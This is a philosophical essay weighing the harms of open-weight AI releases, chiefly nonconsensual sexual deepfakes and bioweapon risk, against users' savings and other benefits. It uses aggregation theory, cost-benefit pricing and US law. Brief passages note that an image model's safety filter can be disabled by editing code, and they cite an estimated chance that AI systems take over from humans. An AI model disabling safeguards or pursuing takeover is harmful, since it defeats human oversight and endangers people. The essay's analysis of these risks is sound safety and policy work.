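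According to the same entry, catastrophe can override permissions as well as prohibitions. A developer that is normally free to publish what it likes may lose that freedom when publication threatens enough lives. Much then depends on whether the risk is counted for all open models together or for each release. Suppose the threshold is a thousand expected deaths a year. The assumed one-in-a-thousand risk from all open models gave 2,500 expected deaths a year, which would cross it. A single release that adds a one-in-ten-million risk would add a quarter of an expected death, which is far below it. A restriction on open models in general could therefore be justified even if no single release justified one.

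### Rights on both sides

A developer may also claim a right to publish its weights as speech, and an adult user may claim a right to make erotic images with a willing partner. Kamachee and colleagues accept that some jurisdictions probably protect consensual "nudification" as speech. They also point out that a model needs the same or very similar abilities to make consensual images as to make abusive ones.

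Philosophers distinguish liberty-rights from claim-rights. Someone has a liberty-right to do something if she has no duty not to do it. She has a claim-right if other people owe her a duty, such as a duty not to interfere. An adult's claim-right to make erotic images requires the state to leave her alone, but it doesn't require any company to build her a tool.

A legislature faces a sharper conflict of rights than a developer does. A developer that holds a model back gives up only its own liberty to publish. A legislature that bans the model restricts other people's liberty, and one that does nothing leaves women exposed to abuse. Nozick opposed letting a government coerce people for the general good, but he thought protecting rights was its proper job.

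Some philosophers deny that real rights ever conflict, because they think each right has exceptions built into it. On their view, a right to publish software never included a right to publish an undressing app. This works well enough for the app, whose purpose is to violate someone's rights. It is less convincing for a general image generator, because nobody can write the exception without first deciding which interest should prevail. W. D. Ross instead treated duties as considerations that can override one another. On one reading of Ross, an overridden duty still has some force, and the person who set it aside may owe an apology or compensation. A developer that was right to release its model might then owe victims help finding and removing images made with it. Courts often take a related approach, balancing one right against another.

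### How to release before whether to release

These objections leave a duty narrower than a ban on release. Developers must not commit the wrong themselves or publish tools made for it, and they must take reasonable care that their general-purpose models do not help others commit it. This duty applies first to how developers prepare a model. Kamachee and colleagues similarly argue that developers can greatly reduce sexual abuse without a ban on powerful open models.

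For an image generator, taking care would mean keeping abuse material out of the training data, and probably most pornography too, since filtering seems to have made one version of Stable Diffusion much less popular for sexual images. It would also mean making the model resist retraining and having testers try to retrain it before release. A separate safety filter does little, because users can switch it off by editing a line of code. If the developer has the resources, offering hosted access before release would show how people try to misuse the model.

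Arkansas has put a similar idea into law. Act 827, from April 2025, lets the state's attorney general sue the developer of an image generator that someone has used to make deepfakes, if the developer lacked "reasonable safeguards". The Act does not ban open weights. But deciding whether safeguards are reasonable means comparing their cost with the harm they would prevent, which brings back some of the trading that side constraints were supposed to exclude. A requirement that a large company could easily meet might be too expensive for a university laboratory.

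Attention to method also cannot always settle whether to release a model. Even a carefully prepared image generator will lead to some abuse, and if the remaining harm is grave enough, the developer should keep the model on its own servers. Developers may not know how to prevent a capable published model from helping with biological weapons, since the evidence on filtering is mixed. If no safeguard lasts, the developer cannot release the model carefully, so a duty to release carefully requires withholding it. A company with both a text model and an image generator could publish the text model after testing it for biological risks and offer the image generator only as a hosted service.

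## Many small gains against a few grave losses

Suppose a company has taken reasonable care with an open image generator and is deciding whether to release it. Ten million people would each save $50 by using it instead of a hosted service. Abusers would use it to make and share sexual images of 5,000 women without their consent. These figures are invented, but many real benefits of open models are also small for each person, while some of the harms are grave.

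The savings come to $500 million, or $100,000 per victim. If we simply add up the gains and losses, release is better only if the wrong to each woman counts for less than $100,000. With twenty million users, the break-even figure would be $200,000. Philosophers call this adding up across people "aggregation". It would be controversial even if everyone agreed on a sum for each woman's loss, because it implies that enough $50 savings could outweigh any wrong.

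### Worse for whom?

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, denied that different people's losses add up. He imagined owning a drug that could save either David, who needs all of it, or five strangers, who need a fifth each. If someone told David that five deaths are worse than one, he could ask, "Worse for whom?", because no one would lose more than one life. If all six were strangers to him, Taurek would toss a coin to give each of them an even chance, and he would do the same with fifty people on the other side. He thought someone saving equally valuable objects from a fire should save five rather than one, because what matters is their value to her, whereas a person's loss matters because of what it means to that person.

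Taurek took the same view of lesser harms. He wrote that mild headaches in a large crowd do not "add up to anyone's experiencing a migraine". Likewise, nobody saves $500 million when ten million people save $50 each. It would be contemptible for one user to ask a woman to put up with sexual images of herself so that he could save $50, and on Taurek's view it would be no better for ten million users to ask together.

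Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, quotes T. M. Scanlon's best-known example, which involves unequal losses. Electrical equipment has fallen on Jones in the transmitter room of a television station. It has crushed his hand and is giving him extremely painful shocks. To free him, rescuers must turn off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that has an hour left. Scanlon thought they should rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching. Bertram doubts, half-jokingly, that most people would agree.

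Scanlon's answer follows from his general theory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains, he held that an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle only on their own behalf, so viewers cannot pool their complaints, and no single viewer has a complaint as strong as Jones's.

Refusing to add up people's claims has bad consequences, including for victims of abuse. On Taurek's view, a charity that could protect either 5,000 women or one other woman would have no reason to prefer the 5,000. Some contractualists avoid this result by letting equal claims cancel out one by one, which leaves 4,999 claims in favor of the larger group. But this works only when the claims are equal. Derek Parfit's discussion suggests a harder case, in which either one person suffers agony for a hundred years or a million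 people each suffer it for a hundred years minus a day. Compared one to one, the single person has the stronger complaint, so the million would have to suffer, which is very hard to believe.

### From one death to many headaches

Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, argued that if enough lesser harms can outweigh a slightly greater one, enough minor harms can outweigh a very grave one. Some number of severe mutilations is worse than one death. Some larger number of slightly lesser injuries is worse than those mutilations, and so on down through broken ankles and sprained ankles to mild headaches. If "worse than" is transitive, some finite number of headaches is worse than a death. Anyone who rejects this conclusion must either give up transitivity or find a step where no number of the lesser harms outweighs the greater one. Norcross thought that no such step was plausible, since placing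 it between death and mutilation, for example, would make one death worse than the mutilation of everyone in the universe.

Norcross also argued that most people already accept trades of this kind. The United States could save many lives with a national speed limit of 50 miles per hour, but few people think it must adopt one, even though faster drivers gain only convenience. He examined several attempts to show that this differs from killing an innocent person to prevent headaches. One is that nobody can identify the people faster traffic kills. He replied by imagining a governor who wants to kill the few survivors of a disaster in New York. Bombing the city without learning who they were would be no better than rounding them up and recording their names before killing them. Another is that the victims also benefit from fast roads, but some are children or pedestrians, and some never go near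 a car and die from car pollution.

Norcross (1998) gives a shorter argument, based on risk, in *Great harms from small benefits grow*. It is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of dying, because that risk would be expected to kill five. But people run such risks to avoid a day's headache. If it is better for five million people to run the risk than to have the headaches, then one death is better than five million headaches.

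The speed limit argument is the most persuasive of these because it draws on what people accept in practice, not just what they say about imaginary cases. But their reason for accepting it may not be that the total gains outweigh the losses. Most road users accept a tiny risk in return for a benefit to themselves, whereas a woman whose classmate makes sexual images of her has accepted no such exchange.

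### Claims serious enough to count

Alex Voorhoeve, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, proposed a form of limited aggregation, which adds up some people's claims but not others'. He set out the principle again in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (2015). Everyone with something at stake has a claim, which is stronger the more they stand to gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. The judge adds up the relevant claims, weighted by strength, and ignores the rest.

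Voorhoeve tests whether a claim is relevant by imagining that its holder cares about his own interests as much as morality allows. A man about to become paraplegic is allowed to spend his own money to prevent it, even if the same money could save a stranger's life. His claim is therefore relevant when weighed against a death, and enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh one death. A man with a headache is not allowed to put his comfort before a stranger's life, so no number of headaches can outweigh a death.

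Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people in which 64% gave this pair of answers. Another 31% said that neither paraplegia nor headaches could ever outweigh a death, and only 4% said that both could. Most respondents were philosophy students at his university or subscribers to a philosophers' mailing list, so the result is weak evidence of what the public thinks. It does show that the pattern appeals to people other than those who have defended it in print.

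### Savings, a medical discovery and freedom of expression

Voorhoeve wrote about public health services that are certain of their results and treat harms that nobody caused. With open models, abusers cause the harm and developers unintentionally help them. This probably makes the test stricter. The man facing paraplegia may keep his money while a stranger dies, but he may not take the stranger's medicine. People who benefit from a release that exposes others to abuse are somewhere between these two cases.

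Even on the lenient version, the $50 savings are not relevant claims, because anyone should give up $50 if doing so would stop sexual images of a stranger from circulating. This holds whether there are ten million users or ten billion. But suppose the same $500 million went to 50,000 people at $10,000 each, and each of them would otherwise lose a small business. Someone in that position may plausibly put her livelihood before a stranger's freedom from such images. There would then be ten relevant claims for every victim, and the judge would have to compare their strength. To use this method, a judge therefore needs to know not only the total savings but also how much each person gains and what difference it makes to that person's life.

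Now suppose the release would also lead a laboratory to a treatment that saves 200 lives, and that the laboratory could not have found it with a hosted model. The strongest claims are now on the side of release, so the test is whether a woman may refuse to let sexual images of herself circulate among everyone she knows, even if letting them circulate would save a stranger's life. If she may, all 5,000 claims count and could outweigh the 200 deaths. Otherwise, a single life saved would justify the release however many women it harmed. That seems wrong, which is some reason to think the claims of the worst-affected victims are relevant to a death. The $50 savings would still count for nothing against the women's claims, so they could not decide the matter even if the other considerations were closely balanced.

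Losses of free expression vary too much to be given the same weight. A hobbyist who cannot illustrate a story as he likes has lost something, but he should give it up to spare a stranger this abuse. Someone may have a claim as strong as a victim's if her family or government would punish her for what she writes and she can write safely only with a model on her own computer. Silencing her would be a graver loss than ten million small inconveniences combined.

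Voorhoeve measures claims by well-being, which works poorly for freedom of expression and even worse for dignitary harm. A woman who never learns that an image of her exists may have lost no well-being. Contractualists can also consider objections that don't depend on well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone may object to a racist principle because it is disrespectful, not only because it burdens them. Similarly, a woman can object to a rule that treats her body as raw material for other people's pictures, and an adult can object to one that treats all erotic writing as suspect. A judge who uses limited aggregation for open models should count objections to disrespect as well as objections to burdens.

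### Judging beforehand and judging by the outcome

The victims in the example have so far been 5,000 specific people, but when the developer decides, nobody knows who they will be. A judge can ask whether the release is acceptable to each person given her prospects beforehand (*ex ante*) or given what happens to her (*ex post*).

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends judging a policy by each person's prospects before the outcome is known, as a way, in the words of the subtitle, "to count the numbers without aggregating". His examples include mass vaccination. Suppose a disease will paralyse one leg of every child in a country, and a vaccine prevents this but kills one child in a million. If ten million children receive it, about ten will die. The programme consists of ten million separate gambles, each a good one for the child who takes it. Every parent therefore has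 reason to accept, and nobody needs to weigh some children's legs against other children's lives.

Judging only by outcomes seems to rule out ordinary activities such as driving. In a large city, cars will kill somebody even if every driver is careful, and that person will have a stronger complaint than anyone who would have had to take the bus. Judging beforehand avoids this problem, because most people gain more from cars than they lose from the risk.

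The risk of an epidemic looks acceptable beforehand. If open models add a one-in-a-thousand annual chance of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people, as assumed earlier, each person's added risk of death is about one in three million a year. Someone who saves $50 a year might reasonably accept that, since it is a third of the risk that Norcross expects people to run to avoid a headache. But if the epidemic happens, 2.5 million people will die, and none of them will have gained anything comparable to what they lost.

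Judges who look at outcomes can soften this by discounting a complaint for the chance that nobody will ever have it. But even a complaint divided by a thousand is as strong as an objection to a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying, and few people would run that risk for $50. The two standpoints therefore lead to opposite conclusions about open models as a whole. They may lead to the same conclusion about a single release that adds only a one-in-ten-million chance of such a complaint, because the complaint is then discounted ten thousand times more.

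The risk of sexual images is less evenly spread. Suppose the 5,000 victims will come from a population of 100 million women and girls, so each has a risk of one in 20,000. If half of the ten million users are women, 95 million women and girls run the risk and save nothing. They are like Jeb, an Amish farmer in the encyclopedia's discussion, who lives under a flight path and wants none of the benefits of flying. One reply to Jeb is that he still benefits from living in a society where people may pursue their own goals at some small risk to others. This reply is weaker for women, because men enjoy the same freedom and bear almost none of the risk.

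Taurek had described this problem long before. He accepted that if nobody on an island knew where they would be when its volcano erupted, they might all agree to send their only rescue ship wherever it could save the most lives, because this would improve each person's chances. But if a minority live permanently in the south, they know the ship will always go north, so they don't have this reason to agree. Women and girls also know in advance which group they belong to.

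Judging beforehand can even be more permissive than simple addition. It compares one woman's one-in-20,000 risk with one user's $50 saving, and these balance if the wrong is valued at $1 million. The break-even value under simple addition was $100,000, because ten women and girls bear the risk for every user who saves money. A comparison between individuals leaves out that ratio.

Sophia Reibetanz's case of the unexploded mine shows the same weakness. A mine will seriously injure one of a hundred workers unless a person, Z, disarms it, which will give Z pneumonia. The injury is ten times as bad as pneumonia. Beforehand, each worker has only a 1% chance of injury and so has a weaker complaint than Z, who is certain to get pneumonia if he or she disarms the mine. Z is therefore allowed to refuse, even though one of the workers is then certain to suffer the worse harm.

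Even a fair gamble cannot excuse some things. Frances Kamm thinks that a city may let its ambulances speed, although this will kill some pedestrians, if it saves five patients for each pedestrian killed. Many people agree, but would not let the city forbid ambulance drivers to brake for a pedestrian in front of them, even if braking meant that five patients would die. Similarly, if a woman asks a website that hosts models to remove one made to depict her, its operators could not justify refusing by telling her that her risk was once low. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that judging a useful but risky practice beforehand cannot explain why the people it harms should receive reasonable compensation.

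### Cycles and reversals

Limited aggregation can rank options in a circle. *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices* (Mann 2022) gives the example of a choice between saving one person's life, saving 100 people from serious injury and saving a million people from headaches. If 100 serious injuries outweigh a death and 1,000 headaches outweigh one serious injury, then preventing the injuries is better than saving the life, and preventing the headaches is better than preventing the injuries. But saving the life is better than preventing the headaches, because limited aggregation treats headaches as irrelevant to a death.

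Voorhoeve tests every claim against the strongest competing claim anywhere among the options. The headaches then don't count, and the right choice is to prevent the injuries. But under this rule, adding an option can change how two others compare. Without the chance to save a life, preventing the headaches would have beaten preventing the injuries. Mann finds that the rule gives the wrong answer in other cases and argues that relevance should be judged only between pairs of options. Mann still defends the general view in a summary from 2026. This is a practical problem for developers, who often have more than two options, such as open release, hosted access and delay.

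Joe Horton has raised what he calls a "fatal dilemma" for limited aggregation. With Mann's figures, a million headaches outweigh 100 serious injuries. If we add one life to the side with the injuries and two lives to the side with the headaches, the second side gains more but now loses, because the life on the other side makes the headaches irrelevant, and one life and 100 injuries outweigh two lives. Versions of limited aggregation that avoid this result lead to another, in which two losing groups combined beat two winning groups combined.

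Hart, in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, calls this the biggest problem for such views but denies that it is fatal. A defender can say that the view should lead us to expect the reversal. On this view, people with headaches have a fair complaint against someone with a serious injury, but should withdraw it when a life is at stake on the other side. This answer is reasonable for someone who already finds the idea of relevance convincing, but it will not persuade anyone who expects a larger addition to help the side that receives it.

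Brown (2022), in *Aggregation and self-sacrifice*, objects that Voorhoeve's test ties aggregation to egoism. Under the test, someone who thinks that people must give up their legs to save a stranger's life has to conclude that no number of lost legs can outweigh a death. It is not clear why a more demanding view of self-sacrifice should make numbers matter less. The objection still allows limited aggregation with a different test of relevance.

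### Limited aggregation and risk

Risk is a more serious difficulty for judging open models. Before any abuse occurs, no woman in the example has a stronger claim than avoiding a one-in-20,000 risk of it, and a $50 saving is plausibly relevant to a risk that small. If so, all the claims count, and the judge returns to simple addition, with a break-even figure of $100,000. If the judge considers the outcome instead, the savings count for nothing. Whether limited aggregation protects the victims at all therefore depends on whether the judge looks at the risk beforehand or the outcome.

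Both standpoints have problems. Suppose a judge who looks at prospects may expose one person to a one-in-a-million risk of death to spare a million people a headache. If the judge does this a million times, with a different person at risk each time, there is a 63% chance that at least one will die. The judge has followed the view at every step and has probably let someone die to prevent headaches, which the view forbids. Horton has raised this kind of objection. But a judge who looks only at outcomes might have to let any number of people suffer headaches to spare one person a one-in-a-billion risk of death. Steuwer, in *Limits to Aggregation and Uncertain Rescues*, argues that attempts to base limited aggregation on outcomes face their own dilemma.

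One promising reply is that it matters how certain we are that there will be a victim. *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* distinguishes positions that someone is known to occupy from positions that may turn out to belong to nobody, and gives priority to the first kind. A capable open image generator will almost certainly have victims, though nobody can name them yet, whereas an epidemic caused by one release will probably never happen. On this reply, the $50 savings can be weighed against the small risk of an epidemic but not against the harm from the images.

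The reply needs a further condition, because cars are also certain to kill somebody. Driving is acceptable because most of the people it puts at risk also benefit from it. Most of the women and girls put at risk by open image generators do not share in the savings, so the comparison with driving is little help to a developer.

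## Putting everything on one scale

A judge who adds up gains and losses needs a common unit. For the open image generator that saves its users $500 million and leads to sexual images of 5,000 women, the break-even figure was $100,000 per woman. But this division doesn't show whether the wrong done to each woman counts for more or less than $100,000. The judge needs a separate figure for that wrong, and figures in the same unit for research, free expression and the risk of an epidemic.

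Someone might be able to construct a common unit even where no obvious one exists. Governments put a price on preventing a death, although nobody sells lives. Whether the scale treats the different effects fairly matters more, and it could fail in four ways. It could omit some kinds of effect, which amounts to counting them as zero. It could count harm to a poor victim for less than the same harm to a rich one. It could let one speculative number settle the result, however carefully everything else was estimated. Or it could produce reasonable totals but misdescribe why an act was wrong. For example, a scale that measured only distress would imply that nobody had wronged a woman who never found out about the images.

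The obvious candidates are money, expected deaths and the severity scores that some analysts give to AI incidents.

### Pricing sexual abuse in prison

In 2012 the US Justice Department issued national standards for preventing sexual abuse in prisons, jails and youth detention centres. Presidential orders required agencies to show that a rule's benefits justified its costs, and to quantify both as far as they usefully could. The Department of Justice's *Prison Rape Elimination Act Regulatory Impact Assessment* (2012) therefore puts a monetary value on having one fewer victim of each kind of abuse.

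The department used two methods. The first, willingness to pay, measures what people would pay beforehand to prevent a crime. Mark Cohen and colleagues had asked a national sample of Americans how much extra tax they would pay to cut various crimes in their community by 10%. From the answers they calculated a value of $237,000 for each rape or sexual assault prevented, or about $310,000 in 2011 prices. The second method, victim compensation, estimates how much money would make up for the injury afterwards. The department added the costs of medical and mental health care to a sum for pain and suffering, which it took mainly from jury verdicts. For the most serious abuse, this gave $480,000 for an adult and $675,000 for a juvenile.

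The department preferred the compensation method. The table shows the prices it produced for adults and the department's estimates of how many people were victims in adult prisons and jails in 2008.

| Kind of abuse | Victims in 2008 | Price per victim |
|---|---|---|
| Non-consensual sexual acts with force, injury or frequent repetition | 78,500 | $480,000 |
| Other non-consensual sexual acts | 20,200 | $160,000 |
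| Ostensibly willing sex with staff | 33,100 | $160,000 |
| Abusive sexual contact, higher category | 15,800 | $5,200 |
| Abusive sexual contact, lower category | 25,300 | $600 |
| Touching by staff only | 26,000 | $600 |

The department clearly considered more than physical force, since it gave ostensibly willing sex with staff the same price as some non-consensual acts. But the prices also imply that abusing one person as described in the first row is exactly as bad as abusing 800 people as described in the last. Anyone who doubts that many small harms add up to a grave one will doubt this ratio, however carefully the department calculated each price.

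Willingness to pay also depends on wealth. A student might be able to pay only $500 to have a sexual image of herself taken down, while a film star could pay $5 million. The same student might refuse $500,000 to let the image stay up. Her two answers differ partly because she has to buy her privacy in the first case and already owns it in the second. The White House budget office generally prefers willingness to pay, which is easier to measure, but if women have a right not to appear in such images, it is fairer to ask how much they would accept to let the images stay up.

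The department avoided the worst of this problem by using one average price for all adult victims of the same kind of abuse. It also considered lowering the price because some members of the public care less about prisoners, but refused because Congress had passed the law partly to counteract that indifference. Another group wanted it to double the willingness-to-pay figure, since a government has a special responsibility for people it has locked up, but the final figure stayed at $310,000. The department could not get these moral decisions from the survey and had to make them before using it.

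### Break-even analysis

The department calculated how much abuse its standards would have to prevent to be worth the money, rather than predicting how much they would prevent. If every facility complied, the standards would cost $468.5 million a year. At the dollar values the department assigned to abuse, they would pay for themselves by reducing the number of victims by about 1,671 a year, less than 1% of the 209,400 people it estimated were victims in 2008. The department thought it reasonable to expect at least that large a reduction. Congress's audit office, the GAO, summarised the calculation in *National Standards To Prevent, Detect, and Respond to Prison Rape* (2012) without challenging it, but its review covered only procedure.

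This is break-even analysis, in which the analyst leaves one number unknown, works out the value at which gains and losses would be equal, and asks whether the true value is likely to be higher or lower. The department repeated the calculation with six combinations of methods for counting and pricing abuse. The required reduction ranged from 1,667 to 2,329 victims a year, so someone could reject the department's preferred price and still accept its conclusion.

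Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who had run the White House office that reviews federal regulations, built a general method on this idea in an article written around 2014. He wants agencies to quantify what they can, acknowledge what they can't, and use break-even analysis to decide what to do when information is limited.

The prison result still depends on which victims the standards protect. Preventing 976 cases of the gravest abuse of adults would cover the cost. If the standards prevented only touching by staff, they would have to protect about 780,000 people a year, nearly four times the total number of victims. A break-even figure that combines harms of different gravity therefore depends on their relative prices, even though it appears to avoid putting a price on abuse.

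For the open image generator, the break-even value is $100,000 per victim. None of the department's categories covers images, because all of them involve physical contact. A judge who thought an image comparable to unwanted touching by staff would use $600 and approve the release, while one who compared it to the less severe non-consensual acts would use $160,000 and oppose it. Break-even analysis worked well for the prison standards because the required reduction was so small, but here people could reasonably choose a figure on either side of the break-even value.

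A break-even value can still identify the easier cases. Suppose the developer filtered the training data and expected 50 victims instead of 5,000, with the same savings. The break-even value would be $10 million per victim, about fifteen times the highest price the department used for any kind of abuse. Anyone willing to use a price at all would probably approve that release. A judge who thinks the developer has a duty that no sum can override would not be persuaded, because that judge would not accept any price.

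Break-even analysis also becomes less useful as the number of unpriced effects grows. If the original release also made 40 safety studies possible, the break-even value per victim would be $108,000 at $1 million per study and $180,000 at $10 million per study. The $180,000 figure is above the price of a non-consensual act in the department's second row, so the conclusion could depend on the value of the research, which is no easier to price than the abuse.

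People can use released weights indefinitely, so a judge must also weigh harms that may occur years later. The department used a 7% discount rate to convert its costs into an annual sum, which treats money spent later as less costly. If a judge discounted future victims at the same rate, a woman whose abuser makes an image of her ten years from now would count for about half as much as a woman harmed today. Discounting makes sense for money, which people can invest in the meantime, but it is much harder to justify counting a wrong for less because the victim was still a child when the developer released the model.

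### Dignity without a price

The department wrote that the rights in the US Constitution express the country's "deepest commitments to human dignity and equality". It called these values paramount among the qualitative benefits of its standards but did not put a price on them. The other benefits it left unpriced included less fear among prisoners who are never attacked, less worry for their families, and less loss of dignity for victims during the collection of evidence.

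President Obama's Executive Order 13563, from 2011, lets agencies consider values that are hard or impossible to quantify, including human dignity and fairness. In *Dignity as a Value in Cost-Benefit Analysis by Rachel Bayefsky*, the legal scholar Eric Posner writes that the order implicitly lets regulators adopt a rule that fails a formal cost-benefit test if the rule advances human dignity.

Leaving dignity out of the prison calculation mattered little, because the priced benefits already seemed to justify the standards and dignity was one more reason for them. But for the open image generator, the savings favour release and dignity counts against it. A judge who added up only the priced effects would therefore be biased towards release, even if they noted in a footnote that dignity was very important.

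One solution is to price dignity too. In *Dignity as a value in agency cost-benefit analysis*, Bayefsky explains that an agency that has to give a number can't defend an expensive rule just by appealing to an abstract ideal. She still rejects pricing, and recommends that agencies describe specifically what is at stake for people's dignity. For sexual images, that would include a woman's control over who sees her in a sexual situation and her ability to post a photograph without inviting strangers to undress her. A judge would learn much more from this description than from the word "dignity", but still wouldn't know how much money would justify putting these things at risk.

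Posner and Sunstein (2017), in *Moral commitments in cost-benefit analysis*, propose that agencies measure something slightly different, namely how much people would pay to prevent wrongs to others. Many people are worse off when such wrongs occur, even if they never meet the victims. They apply this to moral concern for rape victims, among others. If 100 million adults would each pay $5 to keep the image generator from being released, their concern would be worth $500 million, which would cancel out the savings.

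Posner and Sunstein's proposal would include losses that are otherwise left out, but it counts the concern of bystanders in place of the claim of the woman in the image. The value it assigns to protecting her would fall if the public lost interest in her or despised her. The Justice Department refused to allow this in the case of prisoners. Posner and Sunstein themselves accept that preventing losses to people who care is not the main reason to protect moral values.

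### Why statutory damages are not prices

American law already assigns a dollar amount to non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Under the U.S. Code's *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images*, in force since October 2022, the person shown in an intimate image can sue someone who shared it while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that she had not consented. She can recover either her actual losses or a fixed $150,000, plus legal costs.

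Congress wrote that law for real images, and the U.S. Congress' *DEFIANCE Act of 2025* (2025) would extend it to realistic fakes. A victim could sue anyone who knowingly shared such a fake without her consent, made or kept one to share it, or asked for one and received it. She could recover $150,000, or $250,000 if the conduct was connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment, and a court could add punitive damages.

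The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act in January 2026, but it has stalled in the House, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). The House had still not voted on it by 2 December, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026). The campaign group Fight for the Future warns in *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* that supporters will have to start again if the House does not vote before Congress adjourns.

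The $150,000 is a fixed sum that spares victims from having to prove a loss and gives potential abusers a reason to stop. It is the same however many people saw the image. In a 2025 case before the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama, a woman sued over a private video that someone else had shared on Facebook. She sought the $150,000 even though she disclaimed any actual damages. If someone judging the release used that sum as the price of each wrong, 5,000 victims would count for $750 million and the release would fail, even though the sum was never meant to measure what a victim loses.

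More importantly, a court can order the defendant to stop showing the image, and under the bill it could also order him to delete it. Unlike a price, the $150,000 he pays in damages does not buy him the right to keep humiliating the woman who sued him. So a release with twenty million users is not acceptable just because its $1 billion in savings exceeds the $750 million that its victims could claim in court. The $150,000 is still some evidence of how seriously legislators take this wrong, and it makes $600 look far too low.

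The bill also bears on the man who makes a sexual image of a colleague and shows it to nobody. She could sue him for making it if he knew, or recklessly ignored, that it had harmed her or was reasonably likely to. That would probably be hard to show if he kept the image secret and deleted it. Of the Justice Department's two pricing methods, the compensation method would give roughly zero in her case, because she has no medical bills and no jury would have heard from her. Willingness to pay could give a positive figure, because other people might pay to prevent such images even if the victims never learned of them.

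### Counting expected deaths

People who worry most about catastrophe often compare policies by expected deaths. Greenblatt (2025), in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, considers open models good enough to help amateurs make biological weapons. He estimates that releasing them would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with keeping them closed behind strong safeguards.

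He starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, which he says killed about 30 million people, and suggests that the models would raise the chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1% per year". But 0.1% of 30 million is 30,000, and reaching 100,000 with pandemics of that size would require an increase of about 0.33%. The difference may come from worse pandemics or from one attack inspiring others, both of which he mentions. He also stresses that the estimate is very uncertain.

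Greenblatt's figure is 40 times the 2,500 expected deaths a year assumed earlier for open models in general. He assumes a pandemic twelve times as deadly, and his total implies a probability more than three times as high.

Greenblatt values each death at $1 million to $10 million, which gives a loss of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. He doubts that open weights bring benefits that large, since they would have to raise GDP by roughly 0.1% to 1%. The highest estimate given earlier of people's gains from open models supports him, at about $17 billion a year. But if open models cause only 2,500 expected deaths, the loss is $2.5 billion to $25 billion, and the gains might exceed it. On this scale, the case for open models as a whole depends mostly on how many people an epidemic would kill.

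Greenblatt also thinks there is roughly a 30% chance that AI systems will take over from humans, and he expects takeover and other AI-related causes to kill perhaps 20% of people. Open models could reduce that danger, because researchers outside the companies can study them freely and because the models make the public more aware of what AI can do. He concludes that this benefit probably outweighs the deaths from biological weapons.

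The expected deaths, a fifth of the world's population, come to about 1.6 billion, so reducing them by 0.006%, or one part in 16,000, would save 100,000 lives. If the deaths fell in proportion to the chance of a takeover, lowering that chance from 30% to about 29.998% would be enough to offset a year of deaths from open models.

No experiment could detect so small a change in a probability that is itself a guess. The change could also go the other way, since Greenblatt accepts that open models may help outsiders make AI more capable, which he thinks probably increases the danger. If open release raised the risk by one part in 16,000, it would double the expected deaths instead of cancelling them. A minute change in a large risk, here 30%, can dominate a calculation in much the same way as the minute probabilities that give rise to fanaticism.

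Greenblatt adds caveats to his arithmetic, and they are good reasons not to decide by his total alone. He describes the expected deaths as "a large tax in blood" and would not campaign for the release of such models. He says the benefit would shrink if AI companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models, or if society were likely to handle later dangers well. He also thinks a company would be acting aggressively if it published such a model without the approval of a legitimate and impartial body.

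His calculation does not include sexual images. That is reasonable in an article about biological weapons, but anyone who used expected deaths to judge an open image generator would leave out almost all of its victims. The DEFIANCE Act lists depression, anxiety, withdrawal from public life and suicidal thoughts among the possible effects of sexual deepfakes, and a woman could suffer all of these without being counted if she survived.

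Health services have a broader measure, the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which counts years of life and gives less weight to years in poor health. Suppose a circulating sexual image of a woman reduces her quality of life by a tenth for two years. She loses 0.2 QALYs, and 5,000 victims lose 1,000. If a person who dies early loses 40 QALYs, that total equals 25 deaths. The single release considered earlier added a quarter of an expected death from an epidemic each year. With these invented figures, the harm from the images would be 100 times greater than a year's risk from the epidemic, even though a count of expected deaths would include only the epidemic.

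QALYs still leave out the wrong done to women who never learn of the images, and they count a loss of free expression only if it makes someone's life worse. The exchange rate between harms can also cause trouble. If a judge decides that harming 200 women in this way is as bad as one death, as these figures imply, the harm to victims counts heavily in a decision about one image generator. But if the judge then adds Greenblatt's takeover risk, a change of one part in 16,000 outweighs the harm to 20 million women.

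Eckersley (2019) discusses a more general form of this exchange-rate problem in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*. If a rule combines two values at a fixed rate that seems reasonable today, a large change in circumstances can make one of them irrelevant. He also argues that proofs from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people, apply to QALYs and to the price that US regulators put on a death. According to one of these proofs, every complete ranking of populations has at least one implication that most people find unacceptable. For instance, it may place an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living above a smaller and very happy one. Such proofs matter more when judging the risk of human extinction than when judging the harm of sexual images. Eckersley conjectures that similar results hold for freedom,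 knowledge and fairness.

### Severity scores

Some analysts give each AI incident or risk a severity score, for example from 1 for a minor harm to 5 for a catastrophe. They may multiply it by a likelihood score to get a single number. This looks more modest than putting a price on abuse, and it lets them compare a sexual deepfake with a biological weapon in the same table.

Multiplying severity by likelihood can reverse the ranking of two harms depending on how the severity levels are numbered. Suppose NCII scores 3 for severity and 5 for likelihood, because it is nearly certain to happen, while a mass-casualty attack scores 5 for severity and 1 for likelihood. The products are 15 and 5, so the images appear to be the greater problem. If the five severity levels are instead numbered 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, the products become 500 and 10,000, and the attack appears far worse. Both sets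 of numbers put the levels in the same order, so an analyst who knows only the order has no basis for choosing between them. Choosing requires knowing how much worse each level is than the one below. Judging that is the hard comparison, and the analyst has to make it before assigning the scores.

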